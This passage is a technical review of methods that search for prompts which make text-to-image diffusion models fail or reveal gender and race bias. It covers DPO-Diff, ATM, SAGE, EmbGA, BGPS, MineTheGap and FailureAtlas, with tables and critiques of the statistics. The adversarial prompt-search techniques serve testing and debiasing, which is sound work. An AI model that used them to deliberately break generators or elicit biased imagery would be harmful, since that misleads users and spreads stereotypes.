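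Wang, Liu and colleagues keep $\eta$ at 1, so the generator always receives a blend of words during the gradient stage. They start the original word's parameter at 1 and the others at 0, and keep all of them between 0 and 3. If these parameters replace $\log\alpha_i$ in the formula, one of six words can get at most 80% of the weight before the random numbers are added. The generator may therefore fail on a blend without failing on any of its words alone.

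A second stage deals with this by testing real prompts. DPO-Diff draws 20 prompts from the learned weights and uses them to start an evolutionary search, scoring the images the prompts produce.

### The shortcut text gradient

To adjust the weights, DPO-Diff needs a gradient from the image back to the words. Wang, Liu and colleagues estimate that backpropagation through 50 denoising steps of Stable Diffusion would take about 750 GB of memory. Their shortcut text gradient needs the same small amount of memory however many steps the sampler takes:

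1. Run the sampler from the starting noise to step $t$ without tracking gradients.
2. Run $K$ more steps with gradients on.
3. Estimate the finished image directly from the half-finished one, and score the estimate.

The estimate comes from solving the noising equation for the clean image:

$$\hat x_0=\frac{x_{t-K}-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-K}}\;\hat\epsilon_\theta(x_{t-K},t-K)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-K}}}$$

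They set $K=1$ and raise $t$ from 15 to 25 during the optimisation. The gradient was much smaller near both ends of the denoising process, where the picture is almost pure noise or almost finished.

This shortcut works for words because the prompt enters at every denoising step. But it leaves out the prompt's effect on the steps before $t$, which determine much of the picture's layout. A word that causes a failure by changing the layout early on may therefore get too little weight. The evolutionary stage can still find such a word because it scores complete images.

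Wang, Liu and colleagues also tried optimising free vectors but struggled to get the search to converge, even on toy examples. They suspect that the gradient is too noisy for such a large continuous space. SAGE succeeded with embeddings, so this isn't a general obstacle, although SAGE optimised only one vector and accepted any failure that removed the object.

### How often the rewordings failed

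Wang, Liu and colleagues tested DPO-Diff on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 300 prompts for which the generator initially did well, using two random seeds for each. A third of the prompts came from DiffusionDB, a collection of users' prompts, a third were captions from COCO, and ChatGPT wrote the rest. The CLIP loss in the table is $\theta^2/2$, where $\theta$ is the angle in radians between CLIP's encodings of the image and the original prompt, so a higher loss means a worse match. A higher HPSv2 score is better.

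| Source of prompts | CLIP loss before | CLIP loss after | HPSv2 before | HPSv2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDB | 0.76 | 0.86 | 75.3 | 40.5 |
| COCO | 0.77 | 0.94 | 75.3 | 45.9 |
| ChatGPT | 0.77 | 0.95 | 73.6 | 39.7 |

The search optimised the CLIP loss, so one would expect a rise. HPSv2 is also based on CLIP and may share its errors.

The choice of prompts also accounts for some of the rise. Most prompts have a loss between 0.75 and 0.85, and the researchers selected prompts below 0.8, so an ordinary rewording would tend to have a slightly higher loss. The increases for COCO and ChatGPT go well beyond this range, but the one for DiffusionDB barely does. A related test, in which replacing words with random synonyms raised the average loss by no more than 0.015, suggests that harmful rewordings are uncommon. However, the generator already did badly on the prompts in that test,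 so they had less room to get worse.

Five judges without a background in machine learning also compared the images, using a list of key concepts for each prompt. Ties counted as failures, as did successes that depended on a changed meaning. By this standard, DPO-Diff succeeded for 44% of prompts. The judges saw only the 100 prompts that the paper calls the "most broken", so the rate for all 300 may be lower. They also had no random rewordings for comparison. Images from two similar prompts can differ by chance in how many concepts they show correctly, so some of the 44% may be due to chance rather than the search.

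Tests with 30 prompts compared the search stages. The gradient stage did best with few attempts but soon levelled off, and evolutionary search overtook it with enough attempts. Combining the two did best overall. The evolutionary stage needs only images and scores, so a tester could also use it alone on a closed generator.

### When the reworded prompt asks for something else

The requirement that a reworded prompt keep its original meaning is hard to enforce. One DPO-Diff search turned a painter working on a "vibrant canvas" into a craftsman working on a "vivid masterpiece". A picture of a woodcarver would suit the second prompt but not the first. Another search replaced "a cinematic scene from Berlin" with "a cinematic shot from Metropolis", which could refer to the 1927 film. The automatic score still compares the image with the original prompt, so it penalises a generator that follows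 the new wording.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Text-to-image Diffusion Models against Real-world Attacks* (2023) argues that word replacements need stricter limits for image generation than for text classification. Replacing one word in a film review rarely changes whether the review is positive, but replacing one word in an image prompt may change what the picture should show.

The problem is more severe in Auto-attack on Text-to-image Models (ATM), which Du and colleagues used to find the merged and ambiguous objects described earlier. ATM also uses the Gumbel-Softmax, but it can choose any word in the vocabulary. It keeps the noun for the desired object and can replace the other words or add new ones. Two penalties discourage changes in meaning and sentences to which a language model assigns low probability. A CLIP classifier then checks whether the image still shows the object.

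Du and colleagues ran ATM on Stable Diffusion for all 1,000 ImageNet categories. They used short prompts, which were "A photo of" followed by the category's name, and long prompts, which were descriptions written by ChatGPT.

| Prompts | Search | Success by classifier | Text similarity to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Random | 79.2% | 0.69 |
| Short | ATM | 91.1% | 0.72 |
| Long | Random | 41.4% | 0.94 |
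| Long | ATM | 81.2% | 0.84 |

Random changes alone broke most short prompts. ATM beat random search by a much larger margin on long prompts, but random search changed those prompts less, so the gradient may not explain the whole gap.

No people judged the images, so the classifier's errors also count towards the success rate. A CLIP classifier recognised the object in only 82.0% of images from unaltered short prompts and 78.8% from unaltered long ones. Du and colleagues repeated the evaluation with three classifiers and counted a success only if all three missed the object. The rate for short prompts stayed at 91.1%, but the rate for long prompts is reported as 81.8%, higher than before. A stricter rule can't raise the rate on the same images, so this figure is either a misprint or a result from different images.

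Without either penalty, ATM's success on long prompts rose to 91.3%, but text similarity fell to 0.37. Even with both penalties, some prompts no longer describe the original object. A definition of clogs became "a type of camouflage" with a "rigid beak", and a couch became an upholstered couch "of weapons". These prompts keep the original noun, but it's hard to know what a correct picture would look like.

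### What ATM revealed about the generator

Some of the failures ATM finds are informative even if few people would type the prompts. In a long description of a mountain, replacing the word "peak" with "peafowl" made the mountain disappear from the image. Du and colleagues then encoded "A photo of a mountain" and "A photo of a peafowl" separately and gave both encodings to the generator. The mountain was still almost entirely absent. The text encoder could not have mixed up the two objects, so the failure must arise at least partly during denoising.

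Their explanation is that some objects take shape faster than others and set the outline first. They measured how similar each unfinished image was to the finished one, and found large differences in speed among 1,000 images from various categories. These differences don't show that speed determines which object vanishes. A better test would measure how fast each object forms on its own and use that to predict which object vanishes in many pairs.

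They also found that a word's position can matter. In the description of clogs, replacing "footwear", which comes before "clogs", with "pistol" produced a pistol. Replacing "Dutch", which comes after "clogs", still produced clogs. The pattern was reversed for other objects, so earlier words don't always have more influence.

### Failures that a word list excludes

SAGE uses a list of suggestions from a language model, which usually keeps its prompts readable. The prompts don't need to preserve the meaning of an earlier prompt. The table compares SAGE's compromises with those of the other methods.

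| Method | Available words | Main sacrifice | Access to the generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEZ | CLIP's whole vocabulary | Readability | None during its image-matching search |
| ATM | Whole vocabulary, with the object's noun fixed | Unchanged meaning | Weights |
| DPO-Diff | Up to five substitutes per word | Range of words | Weights, or images alone without the gradient stage |
| SAGE | At least 100 suggestions for the next word | Range of words | Weights |

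PEZ's image-matching prompts can be used with any generator that accepts text. Du and colleagues also show ATM prompts that failed on Midjourney and DALL·E 2, but these are selected examples without success rates. The other searches would similarly have to find a prompt on an open model, with no guarantee that it would also fail on a closed one.

A search can only find failures that its word list allows. DPO-Diff couldn't get from "a cat and fish" to "a cat fighting fish", because "fighting" is not a synonym for "and". It can't add a second object or a negation either. SAGE can add "fighting", but ATM found that "a photo of a warthog and a traitor" gives a military vehicle, and SAGE is unlikely to find this because few language models would put "traitor" among the 100 most likely words after "warthog and a".

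If a search finds no failures, testers can't tell from its success rate whether the generator is reliable or the word list was too narrow. They could estimate how many failure-causing words the list excludes by testing a random sample of words outside it. If 6 of 200 sampled words cause failures, roughly 3% of the words outside the list would too. Testers would still need to check separately whether anyone would use the rare words.

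### Tuning a prompt to one noise array

A search that uses a single noise array can select a prompt that failed only because of an unlucky draw. Suppose 99 of 100 candidate words cause failures in 5% of images and one causes them in 60%. With one image per word, about five ordinary words will fail by chance. If the search picks at random among the words that failed, it has a 12% chance of choosing the bad one. If it generates ten images per word and picks the word with the most failures, the chance rises to about 96%.

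SAGE also chooses each word using a single noise array. Its final test on fresh noise identifies prompts that failed only by chance, but it can't recover a better word that the search passed over. DPO-Diff's two seeds also give little evidence of how often a prompt would fail for users.

More optimisation can make the problem worse. When Du and colleagues extended ATM's search on long prompts from 100 to 150 steps, its success rate fell from 81.2% to 67.2%. They attribute the drop to overfitting, though their experiment doesn't separate overfitting to the noise from other causes.

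Testing every word on ten arrays would take ten times as much computation. Testing all candidates on one or two arrays, discarding those that look harmless and using the remaining computation on the rest would take less. This would still discard some words that cause failures, but far fewer than picking one word after a single image.

### EmbGA: a genetic search between words

Zheng and Fang's EmbGA, from October 2026, uses embeddings without needing gradients. It is designed to recover a concept that appears in a set of images but not in their prompt, such as the red tie a tampered model might always give a president. EmbGA searches for ten tokens that, when added to the prompt, bring CLIP's encoding of the text as close as possible to its encodings of the images.

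EmbGA keeps a population of token sequences. To produce a new one, it blends the embeddings of two parents at each position and sometimes moves the result towards a random token $w$:

$$\hat o=r\,\hat p_0+(1-r)\,\hat p_1,\qquad \hat o'=\alpha\,\hat o+(1-\alpha)\,E(w)$$

Here $\hat p_0$ and $\hat p_1$ are the parents' embeddings, $E(w)$ is the random token's embedding, and $r$ and $\alpha$ are random numbers between 0 and 1. EmbGA then replaces each result with the nearest real token and scores the sequence. A new sequence replaces the parent it more closely resembles only if it scores higher, which helps keep the population varied.

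Zheng and Fang tested six concepts, each with 500 Midjourney images generated from prompts that named the concept. The experiment therefore measures recovery from pictures, not the detection of a tampered model. They compared seven methods under a large budget (4,000 candidates for EmbGA) and a small one (100). Another language model rated each recovered token as explicitly related to the concept (1), implicitly related (0.5) or unrelated (0). The table shows the average rating and the time for one run.

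| Method | Rating, large budget | Rating, small budget | Time, large budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmbGA | 0.088 | 0.034 | 473 s |
| DiscreteGA, which swaps whole tokens | 0.059 | 0.035 | 461 s |
| AutoPrompt, which uses gradients | 0.080 | 0.035 | 313 s |
| EvoPrompt, which uses a language model | 0.077 | 0.077 | 15,319 s |

EvoPrompt used 100 candidates in both cases because of its cost. EmbGA also had the highest average CLIP similarity with the large budget, but gradient methods led with the small one. EmbGA's rating of 0.088 is low in absolute terms, equivalent to less than one explicitly related token in ten. Zheng and Fang treat the sequences as candidate descriptions for people to check.

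They argue that blending allows smaller changes in meaning than swapping tokens. Whether it does depends on which tokens lie between the two being blended. If all tokens were equally far apart, the nearest token to any blend of two would be one of those two. Moving a token towards a random one would then be equally likely to leave it unchanged or replace it with the random one, so EmbGA would behave much like a token-swapping search with half the mutation rate. Real embeddings form clusters, so some blends may lead to a related word. Counting how often the new token differs from both originals would show how much this contributes.

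### Adapting EmbGA to failure search

In concept recovery, the images stay the same, so scoring each candidate takes only one run of CLIP's text encoder. A failure search would have to generate new images for every prompt. At one second per image and ten noise arrays per prompt, scoring 4,000 candidates once would take about 11 hours, and a genetic search repeats this for many generations. The small-budget results are therefore a better guide to how the methods would compare in a failure search, and there EmbGA scored only slightly higher than DiscreteGA in CLIP similarity and no higher in the ratings.

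The search would also have to minimise the average score of new images against the complete prompt, including the added tokens, rather than raise the similarity to a fixed set of images. It would need an evaluator that people had checked on the generator under test, and a language-model penalty to keep the prompts readable. EmbGA has no such penalty, and one of its recovered tokens was an invisible separator character.

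EmbGA's speed advantage over language models would shrink too, because a call to a language model is slow compared with one text encoding, but less so compared with generating ten images. A language model can also generate whole readable prompts.

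## Bias-Guided Prompt Search: a language model steered by internal classifiers

Bias-Guided Prompt Search (BGPS) looks for natural-sounding prompts that don't mention gender or race but still make an image generator draw mostly men, mostly women or mostly people of one race. A language model writes each prompt, guided in its choice of words by small classifiers inside the generator. Plitsis and colleagues presented the method in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference.

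The search looks for a prompt $s$ that maximises

$$J(a,s)=\log P(s)+\lambda\log\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}P(a\mid s,z_i)\Big)$$

Here $P(s)$ is the probability of the prompt $s$ under the language model, and $a$ is the target attribute, such as "male". A classifier estimates $P(a\mid s,z_i)$, the probability that the attribute appears in an image made with noise $z_i$, and $\lambda$ sets the classifier's weight.

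Suppose the language model gives "nurse" a probability of 2% as the next word and "mechanic" 0.5%, and the classifier predicts men in 20% of the images for "nurse" and 90% for "mechanic". With $\lambda=1$, the two words score −5.5 and −5.4, which is nearly equal. With $\lambda=10$, they score −20.0 and −6.4, so "mechanic" ranks well ahead.

The method adapts *Visually Guided Decoding* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2025), which used a language model to find readable prompts that describe a given image. Readable prompts can reproduce the image less closely. With 16 tokens, the language model's prompts were closer to human captions than PEZ's, but PEZ's prompts produced images closer to the originals on all four test collections. With 64 tokens, the language model's prompts also produced the closer images on three of the four. BGPS prompts have at most 20 tokens, so they are closer in length to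 the 16-token prompts.

### One round of the search

BGPS uses beam search, which extends several unfinished prompts, called beams, at the same time. In the occupation experiments, every prompt starts with "A photo of a person working as a". A typical round has five steps:

1. The language model, Mistral 7B, rates the possible next tokens for ten beams. BGPS draws 100 of the 200 most likely continuations, with only a slight preference for the likelier ones.
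2. The generator's text encoder encodes the 100 extended prompts.
3. For each prompt, the denoising network makes one pass over ten half-finished latents. A linear classifier reads the activations in the network's middle layer and estimates the probability of the target attribute.
4. BGPS averages the ten estimates, takes the logarithm, multiplies it by $\lambda$ and adds the language model's log-probability.
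5. It keeps the ten prompts with the highest totals and sets aside any that are complete.

The search returns the best prompt once all the beams are complete or have reached the maximum length. BGPS draws the first token from the language model's full distribution to get a different prompt each time.

A full-length search takes 20,000 passes through the denoising network, or about 2.4 minutes on an H100 graphics card, because it reads the activations early. Completing every image in 50 steps would take a million passes and about two hours per prompt.

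This calculation assumes that BGPS runs the first 25 denoising steps once for each of the ten latents and reuses the results. The published pseudocode repeats those steps for every candidate word, which would require about 26 times as many passes. The reported running time fits better with reusing the results. With reuse, a candidate word affects only one denoising step before the classifier scores it, so the score can miss the word's effect on the early layout. Plitsis and colleagues found little difference when they took the activations from other steps, but this doesn't show how well the score predicts the finished images.

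### What happens to SAGE's four difficulties

BGPS avoids vanishing gradients because it only runs the generator forwards and compares scores. Kim and colleagues also cite vanishing gradients as a reason to avoid gradient-based prompt search. However, in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, Shen, Du and colleagues (2023) found exploding gradients in Stable Diffusion 1.5, as Clark and colleagues did in version 1.4. When Shen, Du and colleagues used the exact gradient to optimise a soft prompt (a set of freely adjustable vectors), 1,000 iterations did not reduce the loss.

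BGPS also makes the discrete search easier because every candidate is a real token, so no optimised vector has to be replaced with the nearest word. It keeps ten prompts rather than one, and scores each candidate on ten noise samples, while SAGE uses one. However, it can only find prompts that the language model is reasonably likely to write.

The other two difficulties, the surrogate loss and the robustness of the evaluator, now apply to the internal classifiers. A search without gradients is less likely to exploit tiny changes that fool a classifier, but it still favours candidates that the classifier misjudges, as SAGE's greedy baseline does.

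### Classifiers that read the generator's activations

The steering classifiers for Stable Diffusion 1.5 come from Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They generated 1,000 images for each class from prompts such as "a male old Indian person", recorded the middle-layer activations and trained a linear classifier for each denoising step. The classifiers were highly accurate, and their accuracy improved as the image became clearer.

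The training labels came from the words in the prompts, so an example counted as male if its prompt said "male", even if the generator drew a woman. A classifier trained this way may recognise the network's response to a gendered word as well as the beginnings of a man's or woman's face. A search can then raise the score by using the word "her" in a prompt, which states the gender instead of exposing a hidden association.

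BGPS instructs its language model not to mention gender, but a large $\lambda$ can outweigh that instruction. Plitsis and colleagues therefore used a language model to help remove prompts that revealed the attribute through an explicit word, a pronoun or a gendered name. Some examples in the paper still contain such clues, including a doctor "deeply committed to her patient's well-being" and an "Angela Davis-style beret".

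The classifiers are small enough to train cheaply for another generator, but the tester needs access to that generator's activations.

### How independent the final labels are

For each finished prompt, Plitsis and colleagues generated ten images and labelled them with separate classifiers from Shen and colleagues. These classify the largest face in each finished image. The gender classifier was trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and the race classifier on FairFace, a collection of labelled faces.

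The two sets of classifiers have different inputs, training images and sources of labels, so an error in the steering score won't necessarily reappear in the final result. But both could rely on the same stereotype, such as treating long hair as female, and the paper reports no human check of the final labels.

The labels are less independent for the two debiased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 in the experiments. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned one version's text encoder using face classifiers trained on CelebA or FairFace. They trained separate classifiers for evaluation, but the BGPS paper doesn't specify which set it used. If it used the classifiers from the fine-tuning, the debiased model might look more balanced than it is. Shen and colleagues saw this kind of overfitting when they fine-tuned the denoising network, where some images got a gender label that people would disagree with.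 They recommend tuning the text encoder instead, which should reduce the risk.

The other debiased version uses DiffLens, from Shi and colleagues. DiffLens identifies features in the middle layer that are linked to an attribute and changes their strength during generation. It finds those features with the same kind of classifier that BGPS uses for steering, and BGPS also works on the middle layer. The final face labels come from a source separate from both methods.

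The two classifiers also use different race labels. The steering classifier has a "white" class, while the final classifier combines white, Middle Eastern and Latino faces into one class. A search towards white faces can therefore appear to succeed by producing Middle Eastern or Latino faces.

### Results on Stable Diffusion 1.5

Plitsis and colleagues compared BGPS with an unguided language model given the same neutral instructions and with a bias-seeking one told to favour the target group subtly while sounding neutral. They generated 100 prompts with each method. The table shows the results for prompts meant to produce images of men. Lower perplexity means the text is more predictable to GPT-2, another language model.

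| Prompts | Images showing men | Perplexity | Prompts revealing gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 53% | 96 | 0% |
| Unguided language model | 69% | 71 | 1% |
| Bias-seeking language model | 85% | 119 | 2% |
| PEZ | 80% | 1,387 | 94% |
| BGPS, $\lambda=10$ | 76% | 53 | 2% |
| BGPS, $\lambda=100$ | 91% | 129 | 17% |

The percentages of men exclude prompts that revealed gender. BGPS at $\lambda=100$ clearly beat the unguided model, but its 6-point lead over the bias-seeking model is only about two standard errors. Much of the effect came from asking for biased prompts, which requires no classifier.

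PEZ's 80% is based on about six prompts, because the other 94 revealed the gender. In the female direction, the paper reports that all of PEZ's prompts revealed the gender but still gives a frequency of 57%. These figures can't both be right if the researchers removed such prompts before calculating the frequency.

This version of PEZ sends the gradient from the steering classifier through just one denoising step rather than a long chain, so its poor results don't show that vanishing gradients made it fail. It also has no language model to keep the text readable or discourage gendered words. The many revealing prompts suggest that gendered words are an easy way to raise the classifier's score.

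PEZ did badly on race for a different reason. Only 30% of its prompts for Black people revealed race, but the rest produced Black people in 4% of images, compared with 6% for the unguided language model and 27% for BGPS at $\lambda=100$. But on the DiffLens version, PEZ reached 57% and BGPS only 24%, so unreadable prompts can bring out a weakness that doesn't show up with the language model's more ordinary prompts.

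### When the target group is less common

The guidance helped most when the language model had trouble finding suitable prompts on its own. In the female direction on the original model, BGPS reached 66%, compared with 46% for the bias-seeking language model. Gendered prompts that the filter missed are unlikely to explain the difference. If five of the 84 remaining prompts had revealed the gender and produced only women, they would have raised the average by about 2 points.

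The table shows the share of images with the target gender for all three versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5. BGPS uses $\lambda=100$.

| Version and target | Human-written | Unguided | Bias-seeking | BGPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, men | 53% | 69% | 85% | 91% |
| Original, women | 47% | 27% | 46% | 66% |
| Fine-tuned, men | 49% | 59% | 73% | 76% |
| Fine-tuned, women | 51% | 36% | 41% | 42% |
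| DiffLens, men | 31% | 44% | 46% | 67% |
| DiffLens, women | 69% | 56% | 65% | 71% |

BGPS failed to find a female skew in the fine-tuned model. Its prompts meant to produce women yielded only 42% women, which is not clearly better than the bias-seeking model's 41% and is below the 51% for human-written prompts. In the male direction, BGPS's 3-point lead is also too small to distinguish from chance.

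A low average doesn't prove that the fine-tuned model has no strong female associations, because the result also depends on the language model that writes the prompts. Without guidance, that model's prompts led to only 36% women, so it seems to write more often about subjects that the generator draws as male. BGPS has to overcome this tendency before it can find a female skew.

Averages can also hide large differences between prompts. On the original model, the human-written prompts gave 53% men overall, but Shen and colleagues found that the shares of men and women within each test occupation differed by an average of 67 percentage points, equivalent to a split of about 84 to 16. Occupations shown mostly as men offset those shown mostly as women, so an even overall split is weak evidence that the model is unbiased.

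Another explanation for the fine-tuned model's balance on human-written prompts is that Shen and colleagues trained it with the same sentence template, though with different occupations. The language model's prompts used another template and added more detail. Even without guidance, they raised the share of men from 49% to 59%, so changing the prompts is enough to reveal some of the remaining bias.

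### Bias within one occupation

In a separate test, BGPS had to continue a prompt about a person with a given job, which removed much of the language model's freedom to change the subject. When steered toward women, it raised the share of women from 21% to 68% for engineers, from 33% to 78% for doctors and from 52% to 87% for nurses. When steered toward men, it raised the share of men among nurses from 40% to 61%.

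These results are better evidence that details such as clothing, mood and setting affect the generator, but the details aren't always neutral. One prompt described an engineer in a red dress with a pearl, so a picture of a woman is hardly surprising. A prompt about an engineer concentrating on a design problem is a more convincing example of bias because nothing in it suggests a man.

Individual examples are also uncertain because each prompt has only ten images. A medical professional holding a stethoscope was male in six of the nine images with a classified face (67%), while one holding a clipboard was male in three of ten (30%). If the object had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 18% of the time.

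Another experiment asked for a person with an object instead of an occupation. The unguided prompts produced men in 10% of images and women in none, so the classifier apparently found no usable face in the other 90%. BGPS's male-directed prompts raised the shares to 54% for men and 26% for women. The increase in men is therefore partly due to more images having a recognisable face. Reporting the share of men among images with a face would separate this effect from any shift towards men.

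### Readability against skew

A larger $\lambda$ produces stronger skew but makes it easier for the classifier to outweigh the language model. Suppose a new word raises the average probability of a man from 50% to 55%. With $\lambda=10$, this increase offsets the prompt being 2.6 times less likely under the language model. With $\lambda=100$, it offsets the prompt being about 14,000 times less likely.

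In the female direction on the original model, raising $\lambda$ from 10 to 100 increased the share of women from 43% to 66% and the share of revealing prompts from 0% to 16%. The effect was similar in the male direction. The higher setting therefore finds stronger associations, but it also produces a larger share of prompts that testers have to discard.

Perplexity understates the loss of readability. At $\lambda=10$, BGPS had a lower perplexity than the unguided language model, but GPT-5 rated its prompts less plausible (2.82 on average, compared with 3.76). At $\lambda=100$, its fluency rating was 2.80, close to PEZ's 2.64, although PEZ's perplexity was more than ten times as high. One BGPS prompt uses a word that no ordinary user would type, describing a scientist "rugbyging" over an equation.

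The prompts remained varied, and at $\lambda=100$ they repeated fewer phrases than those of the unguided model. Invented words also count as variety in such measurements, so the search didn't necessarily explore a wider range of situations.

Even imperfect prompts can be useful for training. Plitsis and colleagues trained the fine-tuned model for another 2,000 steps, either on BGPS prompts or on ordinary occupation prompts. A new male-directed search at $\lambda=100$ produced 47% men on the model trained with BGPS prompts and 71% on the other. Without guidance, the shares were 45% and 57%. Training on BGPS prompts therefore made the model more resistant to the search, but also shifted it towards drawing women in general.

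### Newer generators

To test other generators, Plitsis and colleagues trained new gender classifiers on each one's activations. The table gives BGPS's highest result across the values of $\lambda$ they tried, which slightly favours BGPS because the other methods have only one setting.

| Generator and target | Unguided | Bias-seeking | Best BGPS | BGPS prompts revealing gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
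| Stable Diffusion 2.1, men | 68% | 91% | 90% | 20% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, women | 28% | 44% | 64% | 34% |
| SDXL, men | 73% | 90% | 95% | 20% |
| SDXL, women | 25% | 50% | 83% | 36% |
| Flux, men | 55% | 81% | 68% | 0% |
| Flux, women | 42% | 68% | 53% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, men | 51% | 79% | 71% | 7% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, women | 31% | 47% | 36% | 22% |

BGPS got some of its best results on SDXL. With $\lambda=10$, it already reached 57% women, and none of its prompts revealed the gender. On Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5, which use transformers instead of a U-Net, simply asking the language model for biased prompts worked better than BGPS in both directions.

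The researchers used only one noise sample per candidate on these two models to save computation, and they suggest that this may have limited the search. If each classifier estimate is close to 0 or 1 and men appear in half the images, the estimated share of men has a standard error of 50 percentage points with one sample, compared with 16 with ten. Reducing $K$ from 10 to 5 had little effect on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but reducing it to 1 is a much larger change.

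The steering classifiers may also have worked less well on Flux, where the share of men was 68%, 62%, 66% and 61% as $\lambda$, the weight on the steering score, rose from 5 to 100. If the score predicted the final images well, the share should have risen with $\lambda$. Comparing the steering score with the final labels for the same prompts would help show whether the classifier or the small sample explains why it didn't.

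BGPS could also be combined with the bias-seeking instructions, which the experiments test only as an alternative to it. The language model could propose stereotyped situations, and the classifiers could then choose among them. This might help most in the female direction, where the neutral instructions gave BGPS a poor starting point.

### Searching for bias with images alone

Testers can look for biased prompts without access to activations if they generate complete images. *MineTheGap* (Cohen, Spingarn and colleagues, 2025) uses a genetic search in which a language model writes an initial set of prompts and then changes the most biased ones. The search also adds random new prompts in each round to keep the set varied.

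Their score doesn't require a classifier for each kind of bias. For every prompt, the language model writes $N$ different interpretations, such as nurses of different genders in different settings, and the generator makes $N$ images from the original prompt. CLIP then measures the similarity $S_{ij}$ between interpretation $i$ and image $j$:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\tfrac12\big(Q_\alpha\{\max_j S_{ij}\}+Q_\alpha\{\max_i S_{ij}\}\big)}{\tfrac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}S_{ij}}$$

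$Q_\alpha$ is a low percentile, so the score reflects the interpretations and images with the poorest matches, and a lower score means more bias. For example, if none of the images resembles a male nurse, that interpretation has a low maximum similarity, which lowers the score.

This approach can reveal biases that nobody specified in advance. For "a photo of a nurse", the generators mostly produced images of women, but Stable Diffusion 2.1 also tended to produce greyscale images, and FLUX.1 Schnell often added masks. BGPS's gender classifier would have detected only the skew toward women.

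Cohen and colleagues tested the score on images of professions from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Its ranking had a 0.72 correlation with the size of the gender majority in US employment data, compared with 0.68 for an earlier method. The correlation fell to 0.63 and 0.62 when two other image encoders replaced CLIP. Employment data is an indirect test, because a generator can exaggerate or reverse the imbalance in a real profession.

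The score also depends on which interpretations the language model suggests. If it never suggests male nurses, the score does not penalise their absence. If it suggests many unlikely interpretations, the score may indicate a bias when the generator is only drawing the ordinary meaning of the prompt.

A search that generates complete images may need no more computation than BGPS, whose 20,000 network passes are enough for about 400 images at 50 steps each. With the same number of passes, a tester could take 40 prompts from the bias-seeking language model, generate ten images for each and keep the prompt with the most skewed images. Testing that prompt again with fresh noise would correct for skew that arose by chance. Plitsis and colleagues don't report this comparison, which would show how much the internal classifiers add beyond trying more prompts.

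## FailureAtlas: testing combinations in order instead of following gradients

Testers can also search for failures by listing prompts in advance and working through them in order. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *FailureAtlas*, presented in 2026 at CVPR, a computer-vision conference. Their program combines ordinary nouns with attributes such as colours, materials and weather, generates 25 images for each combination and records those that often fail. It needs only prompts and finished images, and testers can say exactly which prompts it covered.

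### A tree of nouns and attributes

The vocabulary has 758 nouns, which Chen and colleagues call entities, and 437 attributes. The researchers started with a language model's suggestions and added frequent terms from COCO's captions and T2I-CompBench, a benchmark for prompts that combine objects and properties. They kept to general words, so the list includes "tower" but not "Eiffel Tower". They also used a language model to mark which pairs of entity and attribute make sense.

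The combinations form a tree with three layers. The first layer has the entities alone, the second adds one attribute to each, and the third adds another attribute from a different category, so no entity is both big and small. The tree has about 7.36 million combinations, or nodes. A template turns each node into a short prompt that begins with "An image of", and a language model corrects only the grammar.

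Qwen2-VL-72B, a vision-language model, judges the images by answering multiple-choice questions, one about the entity and one about each attribute. The options include up to five similar words from the same category, along with "Others" and "Can not answer". A node's success rate is the share of answers that match the prompt. A node is an error slice if its success rate is below 80%.

Many of the failures involve ordinary requests. SDXL Turbo drew a paper aeroplane when the prompt asked for a paper helicopter, and a round cake when it asked for an oval one. Chen and colleagues also looked at a few examples from newer models. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo often painted a pink tomato red, although it could paint a purple one. Flux.1-dev often failed to make a camera grey but consistently succeeded with other colours.

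### Skipping nodes and choosing their order

Testing the whole tree would take 184 million images. FailureAtlas avoids generating most of them by assuming that extra attributes only make a prompt harder. If "dog" fails, the search skips "jumping dog" and every other longer combination that contains "dog". This pruning keeps the search focused on the shortest prompt that causes a failure.

The counts suggest that the search tests a prompt with two attributes, such as "a small red bird", only if "a small bird" and "a red bird" have both passed. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, about 36 attributes passed for each surviving entity, which gives around 375,000 possible pairs across all entities. The search tested 303,893. If one passing attribute had been enough, it would have tested millions of pairs.

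Within each layer, FailureAtlas uses a small neural network to choose which nodes to test first. The network predicts a node's success rate from embeddings of the node's words, and FailureAtlas retrains it after every 10,000 nodes. Prediction is possible because failures cluster among similar nodes. For example, a generator that fails to show an entity making one large movement often fails on that entity's other large movements.

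Chen and colleagues report that this roughly doubles the speed of finding failures. In the third layer for Stable Diffusion 1.5, the search found 10,000 error slices after testing about 12,500 nodes. Since 44% of that layer's tested nodes failed, a random order would have needed about 22,700 nodes, or 1.8 times as many. Even a perfect predictor would have reduced the number of tests by a factor of only 2.3 compared with random order, because the search still has to test each failing node.

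The predictor saves computation only if the search stops early, since a complete run tests the same nodes whatever the order. The predictor also learns from the judge's outputs, so if the judge often gets an attribute wrong, the predictor will steer the search towards combinations where the judge makes the same mistake.

### Why the better generator has more error slices

The complete searches produced these results:

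| Layer | SD 1.5: nodes tested | SD 1.5: error slices | SDXL Turbo: nodes tested | SDXL Turbo: error slices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity alone | 758 | 162 (21%) | 758 | 91 (12%) |
| One attribute | 134,816 | 113,418 (84%) | 150,170 | 108,111 (72%) |
| Two attributes | 303,893 | 133,850 (44%) | 889,487 | 331,740 (37%) |
| Total | 439,467 | 247,430 (56%) | 1,040,415 | 439,942 (42%) |

SDXL Turbo has 78% more error slices, although in every layer a smaller share of its nodes failed. This happens because of pruning. Suppose two generators can both draw a dog, and the tree contains ten attributes, each from a different category. The weaker generator fails with eight of them, so pruning leaves only one pair of attributes to test. The stronger generator fails with two, which leaves 28 pairs. If half of those pairs fail, the stronger generator has 16 error slices and the weaker one has at most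 nine.

Chen and colleagues warn against comparing the totals. The percentages in the lower layers aren't a fair comparison either, because each generator was tested on a different set of nodes. The two generators had the same test only in the first layer, where the gap of 162 failures to 91 is too large to be due to chance in the images.

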